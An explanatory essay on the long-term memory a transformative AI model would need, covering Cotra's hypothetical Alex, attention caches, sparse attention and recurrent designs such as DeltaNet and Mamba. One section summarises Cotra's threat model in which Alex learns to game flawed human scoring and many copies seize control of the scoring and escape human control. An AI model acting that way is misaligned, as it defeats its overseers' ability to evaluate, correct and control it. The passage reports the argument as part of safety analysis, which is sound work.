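# Long-horizon sequence processing and long-term memory in a transformative AI model

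## What a transformative model would have to remember, and for how long

Long-horizon sequence processing is an AI system's ability to take in a very long series of inputs and act on them as parts of a single project. Long-term memory is the ability to retain something from early in that series and recall it accurately when needed. Human researchers rely on both all the time. A biologist who notices an odd result in March can design an experiment around it in June and cite it in a paper in September.

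Long-horizon sequence processing and long-term memory matter to forecasts about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, chiefly by greatly speeding up science and technology. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, linked these abilities to transformative AI through a thought experiment in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). In it, a company called Magma trains one model, Alex, to do everything a human scientist can do at a desk with a computer, such as looking things up, sending emails, using design software, writing code, talking to collaborators and training further models. Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay contain her sketch of how Alex might work internally.

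### Weights, tokens and episodes

Alex is a neural network, a program that turns inputs into outputs through a very large number of simple arithmetic operations. The adjustable numbers in those operations are its weights. The intermediate numbers it computes from a particular input are its activations, which disappear when the computation ends unless something stores them. Much of the subject of AI memory concerns whether information is kept in the weights, in stored activations, or in a record outside the network.

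Training sets the weights. In gradient descent, the standard method, researchers feed the network an example, look at its output, and change the weights very slightly so that the network would do a bit better on that example. They repeat this until it does well on average. Afterwards, when people use the model, developers normally leave the weights alone, so nothing that a user types has any lasting effect on the network. (Magma is an exception. In Cotra's story the company goes on training Alex on the results of its real research.)

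Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words, single characters or pieces of long words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. The model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again to produce the next. Its context window is the span of recent tokens it can consult directly. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the model's training data. Documents, images, earlier turns and the model's own output take up room in the window.

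Magma trains Alex in three stages. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in large collections of text, video and other data, and then to imitate what a person at a computer would do. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to act in ways that score well. Each task in this stage is an episode, which consists of a series of timesteps. In each timestep, the model takes in an observation and produces an action, sometimes receiving a reward. For a language model, one timestep is one token. Episodes vary in length, as games of chess do.

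Training pushes Alex to maximise the discounted sum of rewards up to the end of the current episode. In symbols, the quantity at timestep *t* is

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r(T)

where r is the reward at each timestep, T is the last timestep of the episode, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Cotra gives no value for γ, but the choice matters a great deal for long tasks. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 timesteps away counts for about 0.004 per cent of its face value, and training would barely register it.

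### Inside Alex

Alex's architecture has to let earlier observations affect later actions. Cotra mentioned two families of architecture that do this. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, uses an operation called attention to look back over the last K observations at once. A recurrent network reads one observation at a time and passes a hidden state, a block of numbers, from each timestep to the next. Cotra made Alex recurrent because that is easier to picture, and told readers to substitute whatever architecture they thought best. She expected that a real system would be more complicated and might mix the two.

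Cotra regarded limited memory as a real obstacle for Alex, the model in her story. Recurrent networks have trouble retaining information for very long, and she added in a footnote that transformers had limits of their own. One of Alex's episodes might start with a strange phenomenon and continue through hypotheses, experiments and an explanation to a finished paper, which she thought could take "many millions of timesteps". She suggested that engineers at Magma, the company developing Alex, might, for example, adopt a different architecture or cut long episodes into shorter chunks, or that years of small improvements might solve the problem. To keep the story concrete, she gave Alex a database.

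With the database attached, a timestep goes like this. Alex takes in an observation, such as an image of the screen, along with its hidden state from the timestep before and any memories that it has just retrieved. It then produces:

- an action, such as a keystroke, or no action at all;
- a store query, which puts something into the database, and a fetch query, which asks for something back;
- a prediction of the final reward for the episode;
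- a prediction of the next observation.

Alex receives whatever the fetch query finds as an input at the next timestep. A "memory" here is a portion of Alex's activations or weights at some moment, though Cotra allows for any other format. The two predictions are meant to help training. Predicting observations should teach Alex how the computer behaves, and predicting the final reward should help it connect a decision to its eventual effect on the task.

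The database is empty at the start of every episode. Cotra compares this to the birth of a clone, which has inherited predispositions (the weights) but no life experience. Memories then build up over the episode, and Alex can discard some of them.

Alex can also use its computer to store information, as a person would, by writing notes in a document, creating tasks in project software and setting calendar reminders. Magma does not have to design any of this, since training will reinforce note-taking if it leads to higher reward. Alex therefore has two memory stores, one for the network's internal numbers and one for ordinary words.

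### What the argument needs from the sketch

Cotra thought the details were highly unlikely to turn out right, but she expected any transformative model from this kind of training to share a few broad features with Alex: some form of sequence processing, a way to store and recall experiences reliably over long timescales, and inputs and outputs flexible enough for many kinds of work. She noted that a good enough solution for sequence processing might provide the memory automatically.

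She wrote in the appendix on Cold Takes that none of her basic points depends on the specifics of the architecture. They do depend on Alex having very general inputs and outputs and being able to "usefully remember things across many timesteps". She considered these properties important both to the case that Alex could have a transformative impact and, for the same reason, to the case that it could be extremely dangerous.

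The first half of that claim is easy to follow, because a model that loses track of its own experiments can't carry a research project from a puzzle to a paper. The second half depends on the rest of Cotra's essay. The people who score Alex's work make systematic mistakes, so behaviour that only looks good will sometimes score higher than honest behaviour. A model that understands its situation would learn to aim for a high score. Later, when many copies of Alex are doing research faster than anyone can follow, they would score higher by seizing control of the scoring than by pleasing the people who do it. If Alex has picked up some other goal, freedom from human control would probably serve that goal too.

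This argument assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this style of training scales far enough, and that safety work stops at the obvious measures. Cotra also said that this scenario was not her main expectation.

She never says exactly which step of the argument would fail without long memory. Presumably she means that a takeover, like a research programme, requires remembering a long plan while carrying it out. In a footnote, she adds that cutting long episodes into chunks might also reduce the risk that a model comes to seek power. If so, episode length would matter for safety as well as engineering.

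### How large the requirement is

"Many millions of timesteps" is vague, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. If Alex takes in one observation per second for eight hours a day, that makes 28,800 observations a day, or 3.6 million timesteps over 125 working days (about six months). If each observation, such as a screen image, takes up an illustrative 1,000 tokens, the whole episode comes to 3.6 billion tokens.

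The leading models of late 2026 have context windows of around one million tokens. OpenAI's developer page for its September model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) gives one million for Gemini 4 Neon, a November release, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the same for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Alex's episode would fill a one-million-token window 3,600 times. One window holds 1,000 of the episode's observations, or just under 17 minutes of work. Anthropic also caps the number of images in a single request at 600, which at one per second is ten minutes.

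Smaller companies advertise longer context or more memory. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, and Riley (2026), in *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*, both reported such launches in December. Riley's headline compares 0GM-2.0 with "leading AI models". If this means 120 times a context window of a million tokens, the model would hold 120 million tokens, one thirtieth of Alex's episode. These are vendors' claims about size, and a large window doesn't guarantee that a model can use its contents well.

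The 3.6 billion figure probably also overstates what a model would need to remember, because it counts the complete record of the work, and one second's screen looks almost exactly like the next. If only one observation in a hundred contains anything new, the total falls to 36 million tokens, or 36 context windows of a million tokens each. That is still well beyond what the leading models can hold at once.

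The difficulty is that Alex would have to draw on the record repeatedly, at any of 3.6 million timesteps, and find the right part each time. Storing the record is easier. At four characters per token, all of it would come to about 14 gigabytes of plain text, which would fit on a single A100, a leading AI chip of 2021 that Cotra says has roughly 80 gigabytes of memory. Reading it once is also affordable. At OpenAI's base price of $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, one pass would cost $36,000, or double that if the text arrives in very long prompts.

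Perhaps no single agent has to remember all of this, a possibility Cotra considered in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). A month of software work splits into pieces much more easily than an hour of debugging does. Manager agents might therefore hand out short tasks and keep records good enough that no agent needs a "holistic, long-term state" of the whole project. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, but might work surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

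She was doubtful because splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. At the rates above, two months is still 1.2 million timesteps and 1.2 billion tokens, so the agent that does the splitting also has a memory problem. People disagree about whether transformative impact depends on solving it.

### Five tests of a reliable memory

"Reliably store and recall" covers several different abilities, and a system can be good at one and bad at another. Five tests help distinguish them: capacity, exactness, correction, duration and selection.

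Capacity is how much the system keeps. It is the easiest property to state as a number, and advertised window sizes measure it.

Exactness is how faithfully the system recalls what it has stored. Research often depends on small details that a vague memory of the experiment would lose, such as a concentration, a minus sign or the version of a program that produced a graph. Models can dependably recall less than their advertised window sizes suggest, because accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows. Anthropic warns its customers about this problem, which it calls "context rot".

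Correction is the ability to replace information that turned out to be false, so that later steps use the new version. If Alex learns on day 40 that a sample from day 10 was contaminated, it needs to recheck every conclusion that relied on the sample. A context window normally keeps earlier turns in full, so the mistake and the correction both remain, and the model has to work out which is correct. Cotra's database allows Alex to discard a memory, but her sketch includes no way to trace what Alex had already concluded from it.

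A context window lasts for one conversation or task. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can run it on a "first in, first out" basis, which drops the oldest material first, so observations from the start of a project may be lost while they are still needed. Alex's database lasts for one episode. Anything that Alex is to carry from one project to the next must get into its weights through training or be kept in files that nobody deletes. A human scientist remembers both the details of the current project and the lessons of earlier ones, but a system might manage one without the other.

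Selection is whether the system stores what will later matter, and it may be the hardest of the five. Alex sends its store query when something happens. A strange instrument reading on day 3 might explain a failure on day 110, but on day 3 it looks like noise. Storing everything only postpones the choice, because Alex would then have to pick the right item out of millions when it sends a fetch query.

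Training gives weak guidance on what to store. The final reward may come 3.6 million timesteps after the decision to store something, and even a discount factor (γ) of 0.9999998 would cut its weight roughly in half by then. One episode also contains a huge number of storage decisions and only one final outcome to judge them by. Cotra's reward prediction is supposed to help, because a model that can estimate the outcome early can get feedback on a bad decision before the episode ends.

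Developers themselves choose some of what a model remembers. In mid-2026, Anthropic's API removed a model's earlier reasoning from the context when the user sent a new message, but kept its answers. This saves a lot of space, but a model might then see its conclusion about a hypothesis without the reasoning behind it.

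## Attention: keeping every past step and looking it up

A transformer keeps a record of every token in its context window and uses attention to search that record each time it produces a new token, so nothing in the window has to be discarded before it is clear what will matter. An odd instrument reading near the start of the window is still available when it later turns out to explain something. But as the record grows, the search gets slower and, past some length, less accurate.

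### One lookup in numbers

A transformer is a stack of layers, often several dozen. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer revises that vector using information from other tokens. An attention layer multiplies the token's vector by three matrices of weights, all learned in training, to produce three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful at this point in the text, the key represents the kind of information the token can provide, and the value is the content itself.

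The layer compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, including its own. It multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results (a dot product), then divides by √d, where d is the width of the key, meaning how many numbers it contains. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give the standard formula. The weight on stored token i is

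a(i) = exp(q·k(i)/√d) / Σ exp(q·k(j)/√d)

where the sum runs over all the tokens j that the layer may consult. The output is

o = Σ a(i)·v(i)

The weights are positive and add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of the stored values.

Suppose a model is reading lab notes and has to look up a temperature. It has stored three tokens. Its query is (2, 0, 2, 0), and each key has four numbers, so √d is 2.

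| Stored token | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (0, 10) |
| "37" | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (10, 0) |
| "warm" | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (5, 5) |

The output is (9.01, 0.99), close to the value stored for "37". Because of the exponential, scoring two points higher than "warm" gave "37" more than seven times the weight.

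Each layer runs many such lookups in parallel. Each one, called a head, has its own query matrix and, in the original design, its own key and value matrices. The layer joins the heads' outputs and mixes them with one more matrix.

Every token keeps its own entry, a property Tan and colleagues call addressability. This makes attention a good candidate for exact recall, because the model can in principle put nearly all its attention weight on a single number that appeared hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier.

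### Why length is expensive

When a model reads a prompt, it compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so a prompt of n tokens takes n(n+1)/2 comparisons in every head of every layer. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about half a million comparisons, and one of a million tokens takes about 500 billion, so a prompt a thousand times longer takes about a million times as many. Better software can avoid storing all the intermediate scores, but as Tan and colleagues note, it still has to make the comparisons.

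Writing is different, because the model adds one token at a time and the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change. The model stores them in a key-value cache so that it needn't compute them again. The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × tokens × layers × key-value heads × width × bytes per number

where the 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. For an illustrative model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128 and 2 bytes per number, this gives 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes, or about 0.25 MB, for a single token. A million tokens take 246 GB. That is more than three 80-gigabyte A100 chips can hold, for one conversation, before the model's own weights take up any room. The text itself is only about 4 MB.

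On the same figures, the 3.6 billion tokens of Alex's six-month project would need 885 TB of cache, compared with 14 GB to store them as plain text.

Reading the cache also takes time, since a full-attention layer goes through all of its stored keys and values for each new token. Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2026), in *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining*, timed this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba. With 64,000 tokens in context, the model took 29.4 milliseconds to produce a token, and loading its weights took only 6.8 of those. They found that full attention was the other main use of time in long contexts, even though the model is a hybrid that replaces most of its full-attention layers with less demanding ones.

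### Storing less

The 246 GB figure assumes grouped-query attention, which divides the illustrative model's 64 heads into eight groups and stores one set of keys and values per group. If each head had its own set, a million tokens would take 1.97 terabytes. Meta's Llama 3 and 4 and Alibaba's Qwen2 and Qwen3 use grouped-query attention. Multi-query attention stores a single set for all the heads, which would take 31 GB. In both designs each head still has its own query, but heads that share keys and values have less freedom to specialise.

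DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a different method, multi-head latent attention, in its V2 model. This method compresses each token's vector into a short "latent" vector, stores that, and computes every head's keys and values from it. The illustrative model stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer (8 heads × 128 × 2), so storing a latent vector of 512 numbers instead would cut the cache to a quarter of its size. However, no head can use any detail lost in the compression.

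Neighbouring layers can also share a cache, and engineers can store each number in fewer bits. Tan and colleagues point out that sharing across heads or layers and using latent vectors reduce the memory each token needs, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Merging several tokens into one entry slows the growth itself. The drawback is serious for research, because the model has to select what goes into the merged entry before it is clear what it will need to look up, and it could leave out a detail as small as a minus sign. Tan and colleagues warn that details left out at this stage are generally unrecoverable.

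### Reading less

Sparse attention reads only some of the stored entries. In its simplest form, a sliding window, each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. This caps the layer's memory use and its computation per token, but the layer can't look up anything older than that.

Batista and colleagues review several attempts to fix this. StreamingLLM also keeps the first few tokens of the text, which lets a model keep writing coherently past the window but doesn't let it retrieve what has dropped out. H2O discards the keys that have received the least attention so far, and it fails if one of them matters later. A long research project is close to the worst case for H2O, because the strange reading on day 3 would get little attention until day 110, and H2O might have discarded it by then.

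The alternative is to keep every entry and repeatedly choose which ones to read. Batista and colleagues added this to six trained hybrid models without changing any weights. Their method divides the cache into pages of 32 tokens and summarises each page by the smallest and largest value of its keys in every dimension. By default, it scores all the pages against the current query every 32 steps. A modified layer then reads the highest-scoring pages, the first 256 tokens and a window of recent tokens. A search program chose how much each layer reads.

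For every model, the search found at least one setting that preserved accuracy on all 21 long-context datasets, with averages within half a percentage point of the original. With 256,000 tokens in context, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model generated text 2.22 times as fast. But the accuracy tests went up to only 64,000 tokens, so they don't show whether the selection still works at the lengths where it saves the most time. The method also saves no memory, because any page might become relevant later and the full cache has to stay in memory.

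### DeepSeek's design

DeepSeek's two V4 models, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), combine compression with selection and accept up to a million tokens. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 43 layers. The first two layers use only a sliding window. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 of the others select what to read and 20 read a heavily compressed version of everything.

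In a selecting layer, one lookup works like this:

1. The layer merges the cache four tokens at a time, so that a million tokens become 250,000 entries. Each entry is a weighted average with learned weights, and it overlaps with the one before, so it draws on eight tokens in all. The same vector serves as both key and value.
2. A small scoring network, the indexer, compares the current token with every entry.
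3. The layer keeps the 512 entries with the highest scores.
4. It applies ordinary softmax attention to those 512 entries and to the last 128 tokens, which it holds uncompressed.

The indexer's score for entry s is

I(s) = Σ w(h) · max(0, q(h)·K(s))

where K(s) is a short key for the entry, q(h) is one of 64 small queries that the indexer computes for the current token, and w(h) is the weight that the current token gives to that query. Negative matches count as zero. The indexer's vectors are a quarter as wide as the main ones and use four-bit numbers, which makes this comparison much cheaper than full attention.

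The other 20 layers merge 128 tokens into each entry and read all of the roughly 7,800 entries that a million tokens produce. These layers give the model a coarse view of the whole window, while the selecting layers give it a detailed view of a small part.

DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens the cache is about 2 per cent of the size of the cache in a common baseline with 8 key-value heads of width 128 and 2 bytes per number. The illustrative model uses the same settings, and 2 per cent of its 246 GB cache is about 5 GB. The quadratic cost is smaller but remains, because the indexer still compares every token with every earlier entry.

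In September DeepSeek went further with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), whose cache takes 890 bytes per token. The saving comes mostly from sharing between layers. Of the model's 40 layers, 38 attend beyond the sliding window, and these share four sets of cache entries. Three sets merge each pair of tokens into one entry and the fourth keeps an entry for every token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. At four bits per number, plus scaling factors, an entry takes 288 bytes and its indexer key about 68. Together they take about 356 bytes, and 2.5 times that is 890.

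A million tokens now fit into 0.89 GB. At this rate, the cache for Alex's whole project would take 3.2 terabytes. Ordinary disks can hold that much, but the model accepts only a million tokens at a time. DeepSeek guarantees to keep this part of the cache on disk for at least 72 hours, so a user can return to a long conversation within three days without paying for the model to read it all again. For a project of 125 working days, the guarantee would have to be longer or the model would have to reread some of the text.

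The sharing makes the model more dependent on a few choices. In the second half of the network, one layer scans the entire window and forms a pool of at most 16,384 candidates. Four later layers each pick 512 entries from this pool, and the rest reuse an earlier layer's selection. If the scan misses the relevant line of a lab notebook, no later layer can retrieve it directly until the next token brings a new scan. The information may still get through from the layers in the first half, which make their own selections. DeepSeek trained the model with the candidate pool in place so that it could adapt to the restriction.

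These methods reduce the resources needed to keep each token, but, as *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) notes, they don't reduce the number of tokens that reach the model. Compaction reduces that number by replacing the text with a shorter summary.

### What goes wrong in a long window

Recall suffers in long windows partly because of interference, which Tan and colleagues note can increase as the set of candidates grows. Softmax divides each candidate's exponentiated score by the sum over all candidates, so adding candidates lowers the weight on the relevant one if the existing scores stay the same.

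If the "37" from the example, with its score of 3, is surrounded by irrelevant tokens that all score 0, its weight falls to 2 per cent with 1,000 of them and to about 0.002 per cent with a million. To keep half the weight, "37" must outscore the irrelevant tokens by at least the natural logarithm of their number, which is 6.9 for a thousand and 13.8 for a million. Training can probably supply this modest increase for a thousandfold longer text. Selection may even help, since entries that the indexer rejects take no share of the weight.

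Similar entries are a harder problem. Suppose the notes contain a second temperature whose key is identical to the first but whose value is (0, 10). Each now gets a weight of 0.458, and the output is (4.89, 5.11), a blend that matches neither reading. A larger lead over the irrelevant tokens would not separate the two. Six months of research would produce many such near-duplicates, such as repeated runs of an experiment or successive versions of a file.

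Corrections create the same kind of conflict, because attention cannot overwrite an old entry with a new one. Attention is known to be weak at keeping up with a long series of corrections (state tracking).

Order is itself an addition to the basic design. If the three stored tokens in the example changed places, the output would be exactly the same. DeepSeek's models use a method called rotary position embedding, which treats the numbers in queries and keys as pairs, each pair a point on a plane, and rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, one pair contributes

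|q|·|k|·cos(φ + (m − n)·θ)

to the dot product, where φ is the angle between the two points before rotation and θ is the rotation per token. Only the distance m − n matters, so the model can learn what "just before" means wherever it occurs.

Different pairs turn at different speeds, and the slow ones cause trouble beyond the trained length. If a pair turns by 0.01 degrees per token, it turns by at most 40 degrees in training texts of 4,000 tokens. At a distance of 8,000 tokens it turns by 80 degrees, which the model hasn't learned to interpret. One remedy that Tan and colleagues describe is to cap the distance, so that the model treats everything beyond a certain point as equally far away, but it then loses the order of distant events.

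DeepSeek instead trained V4 on progressively longer sequences, starting at 4,000 tokens and moving up to 16,000, then 64,000, then a million. But a long sequence doesn't always train the model to use distant text, because DeepSeek packs separate documents into one sequence and blocks attention between them. A million tokens is around 700,000 words, longer than *War and Peace*, and few documents come close. The company says it made a particular effort to collect long ones, including scientific papers.

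Some questions share no words with the text that answers them. For example, a note might say "the freezer failed over the weekend", and much later someone might ask why an enzyme has stopped working. The model computed the note's keys when it read the note, before the question came, and it doesn't revise them. The lookup therefore succeeds only if those keys already encode something like "this could have spoiled the samples". With an indexer, the note also has to score well on a second, smaller set of vectors before the main attention can use it.

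A model can partly get around this by reasoning in text. If it writes "perhaps there was a storage problem", the new words produce new queries that match the earlier mention of the freezer much more closely.

### Scores at a million tokens

In the simplest test of a long window, the model is asked to find one out-of-place sentence in a long text. This is easy for attention because the sentence usually shares words with the question and nothing else in the text is a close match.

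OpenAI's MRCR test is harder. In a long artificial conversation, the user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem on a given subject, deliberately mixed in with many similar requests. The model must then reproduce the answer to a particular one of the repeated requests, such as the third. The score is the mean match ratio, which is the average similarity between the model's output and the correct text.

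At a million tokens, DeepSeek ran MRCR and CorpusQA, a question-answering test that it considers closer to real use. CorpusQA scores are percentages of correct answers, so the two columns below aren't on the same scale.

| Model and reasoning effort | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maximum | 78.7 | 60.5 |
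| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, none | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, none | 37.5 | 15.5 |

DeepSeek ran these tests on its own models, though it's somewhat reassuring that a competitor came first. It left out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI's service failed to answer many of the queries. The scores date from early 2026, and Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so they probably understate what the best systems can do now.

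DeepSeek reports that its models' retrieval on MRCR is very stable up to 128,000 tokens and gets visibly worse after that. The stable range is about an eighth of the advertised window and, at Alex's 1,000 tokens a second, would hold just over two minutes of work.

The largest differences in the table come from reasoning effort. V4-Pro scored 44.7 on MRCR when it answered immediately and 83.5 when it reasoned at length first, with the same million tokens in its window both times. Evidently, most of what it failed to reproduce when it answered immediately was still in the cache, and the lookup had failed. Even at maximum effort, the best model in the table got more than a quarter of the CorpusQA questions wrong.

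## Recurrence: carrying a summary of fixed size

A recurrent network keeps no record of individual tokens, only a hidden state of fixed size (the recurrent state), which it revises with each new token. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write the update as

s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t))

where x(t) is the new input, s(t−1) is the state so far, and f is the function that the network has learned. The state takes up the same room after a million tokens as after a thousand, so the growing cache disappears. The drawback is that the network has to select as it reads. If the strange instrument reading from day 3 doesn't go into the state at once, the network can't recover it on day 110.

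### Vanishing gradients and the LSTM

To train a recurrent network, researchers treat it as a very deep network with one copy of the update for every timestep. Gradient descent then works backwards through the copies to find out how each early step contributed to a later error. Every step back multiplies the signal by a factor that measures how much s(t) would change if s(t−1) changed slightly. For a state of one number, the effect of step t on step T is

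∂s(T)/∂s(t) = ∂s(T)/∂s(T−1) · … · ∂s(t+1)/∂s(t)

If every factor is 0.9, the product over 100 steps is about 0.00003, so an error has almost no effect on how the network learns to process inputs from 100 steps earlier. This is the vanishing gradient problem. The network may have plenty of room to store an early observation, but it gets almost no training signal for doing so. If every factor is 1.1, the product is almost 14,000, which makes training unstable instead.

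Mozer and colleagues recall that this problem dampened enthusiasm for recurrent networks in the 1990s. A standard test at the time, the latch problem, required a network to remember one bit from early in a sequence across a long gap. It was a major motivation for the long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997.

An LSTM has a memory cell c, which in the now usual version follows the rule

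c(t) = a(t)·c(t−1) + b(t)·g(t)

Here g(t) is new content, and a(t) and b(t) are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. The forget gate a(t) sets how much old content stays, and b(t) sets how much new content goes in. Along the direct path through the cell, each step back multiplies the signal by a(t), which the network can learn to keep close to 1. If a(t) is 0.999 at every step, 37 per cent of the signal remains after 1,000 steps, but less than 0.005 per cent remains after 10,000.

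The LSTM was also slow to train. Its gates depend on the previous output through a nonlinear function, so it must finish step 999 before it can compute step 1,000. A training text of 4,000 tokens therefore takes 4,000 consecutive steps, however many chips are available. A transformer with 60 layers needs only 60 consecutive steps, because each layer can process all 4,000 tokens at once. Transformers could make much better use of parallel hardware, which let developers train far larger models on far more text.

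### Linear attention

Linear attention has a state of fixed size and still trains in parallel. It starts from the ordinary attention formula and leaves out the exponential and the division, so that the weight on each stored value is just the dot product of query and key:

o = Σ (q·k(i))·v(i)

The query now multiplies every term in the same way, so the layer can add up the stored pairs first and apply the query afterwards:

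o = S·q, where S = Σ v(i)k(i)ᵀ

The product v(i)k(i)ᵀ is a matrix in which each entry is one number of the value times one number of the key. The layer needs to keep only the running total:

S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ

Softmax rules out this shortcut because the exponential acts on each dot product separately, and the layer can't compute the dot products before it has the query.

With keys and values of width 128, S holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. If each of the 64 heads in each of the illustrative model's 60 layers had such a matrix, the whole state would take 126 MB at 2 bytes per number. The same model's key-value cache reaches that size after 512 tokens.

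Training is fast because two linear steps combine into a single linear step. If h(1) = a(1)·h(0) + b(1) and h(2) = a(2)·h(1) + b(2), then

h(2) = a(2)a(1)·h(0) + a(2)b(1) + b(2)

which again has the form "a number times the old state, plus a number". A computer can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and cover a million steps in 20 rounds. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, describe the usual compromise, which is to split the text into chunks, compute each chunk in parallel, and pass only the state from one chunk to the next.

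### Erasing before writing

Plain addition handles corrections badly. Suppose the values are single numbers and a layer writes 3 and then 5 under the same key, a unit vector k. The state is then 3kᵀ + 5kᵀ, so looking up k returns 8 instead of the corrected value, 5.

The delta rule, which dates from 1960, first looks up what the state already holds under the key and then writes only the difference:

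S(t) = S(t−1) + β(t)·(v(t) − S(t−1)k(t))·k(t)ᵀ

DeltaNet is linear attention in which each write looks up the value stored under a key, then adds the difference between the new value and the stored one, multiplied by a writing strength β between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer starts with an empty state and writes 3 and then 5 under the same key, with β at 1. The first lookup returns 0, so the layer adds 3. The second lookup returns 3, so the layer adds 2, and the key then returns 5. If β had been 0.5 for the second write, the key would return 4.

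Unlike attention, the delta rule can therefore overwrite an old entry, but only under a matching key. It could replace the status of Alex's contaminated sample, but any conclusion stored under a different key would stay the same.

This update is also one step of gradient descent on the squared error between S·k and v, so the state behaves like a small network that is trained as the model processes the sequence. Some newer designs replace the matrix S with a deeper network.

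### Forget gates and the Mamba line

A state that only gains content eventually fills up. Mamba-2, a recurrent design from 2024, multiplies the whole matrix at each step by a gate α(t) between 0 and 1:

S(t) = α(t)·S(t−1) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ

Every stored pair fades at the same rate, so the layer can't drop one outdated pair without weakening the rest. The delta rule has the opposite problem, since it replaces one pair at a time and can't clear the state quickly when the text moves on to a new subject. Gated DeltaNet, the design that Yang and colleagues proposed, combines the two:

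S(t) = α(t)·S(t−1)·(I − β(t)k(t)k(t)ᵀ) + β(t)v(t)k(t)ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. An α near 0 wipes the state, and an α of 1 gives the delta rule.

They tested models with 1.3 billion parameters on finding one item hidden in a longer text. The scores are percentages.

| Item to find | Length in tokens | DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
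| Pass key | 8,000 | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Number | 4,000 | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Long identifier | 4,000 | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

The combination helps, but even at 4,000 tokens all three designs failed most of the time when they had to reproduce a long identifier character by character. At 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet's score for finding a number also fell, to 29.6.

Mamba's designers came to nearly the same formula from control theory. A state-space model describes a state h that changes continuously under an input x, according to h′ = A·h + B·x, with output C·h. Cutting time into steps of length Δ gives

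h(t) = exp(Δ·A)·h(t−1) + Δ·B·x(t)

S4, an early model of this kind, used the same A, B and Δ for every token. The first Mamba computed Δ, B and C from the current token, which made the model selective. If A is −1, a Δ of 0.001 keeps 99.9 per cent of the state and writes almost nothing to it, while a Δ of 3 keeps 5 per cent and writes strongly. The model can therefore process filler tokens with almost no change to what it has stored. Mamba-2 simplified A so that the formula became linear attention with a forget gate, in which B is the key, x the value and C the query.

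*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the conversion into steps more accurate, had the chip do more arithmetic for each number it reads from memory, and let the state rotate as well as shrink. With 1.5 billion parameters, the stronger of its two versions averaged 57.6 per cent on standard language tests, against 55.4 per cent for a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. The basic version took about as long as an optimised transformer to process and generate text at 512 tokens, and one seventh as long at 16,384.

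Even with selective gates, retaining information for months is very hard. For half of a stored value to remain after the 3.6 billion tokens of Alex's project, α would have to average about 0.9999999998.

### How much fits into the state

Looking up a stored key k(j) in plain linear attention, with keys of length 1, returns

S·k(j) = v(j) + Σ (k(i)·k(j))·v(i)

where the sum runs over all the other stored pairs. The first term is the right answer and the sum is interference. The interference is zero if all the keys are at right angles to each other (orthogonal), and *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) notes that it stays small if they nearly are.

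A 128-dimensional space has at most 128 directions at right angles to each other, so a 128-by-128 state can keep at most 128 such keys fully separate. Suppose a 129th key points equally in all 128 directions. Its dot product with each earlier key is 1/√128, or 0.088, so looking up an earlier key returns that key's value plus about 9 per cent of the new one. Looking up the new key returns its value plus about 9 per cent of each of the other 128 values. If the values are unrelated and equally long, this combined interference is about as large as the new key's own value.

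*Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) points out an advantage of a fixed-size summary: its recall gets worse gradually, whereas a memory that evicts entries loses them completely. Forget gates and the delta rule make better use of the state's space, but increasing its capacity requires enlarging the state.

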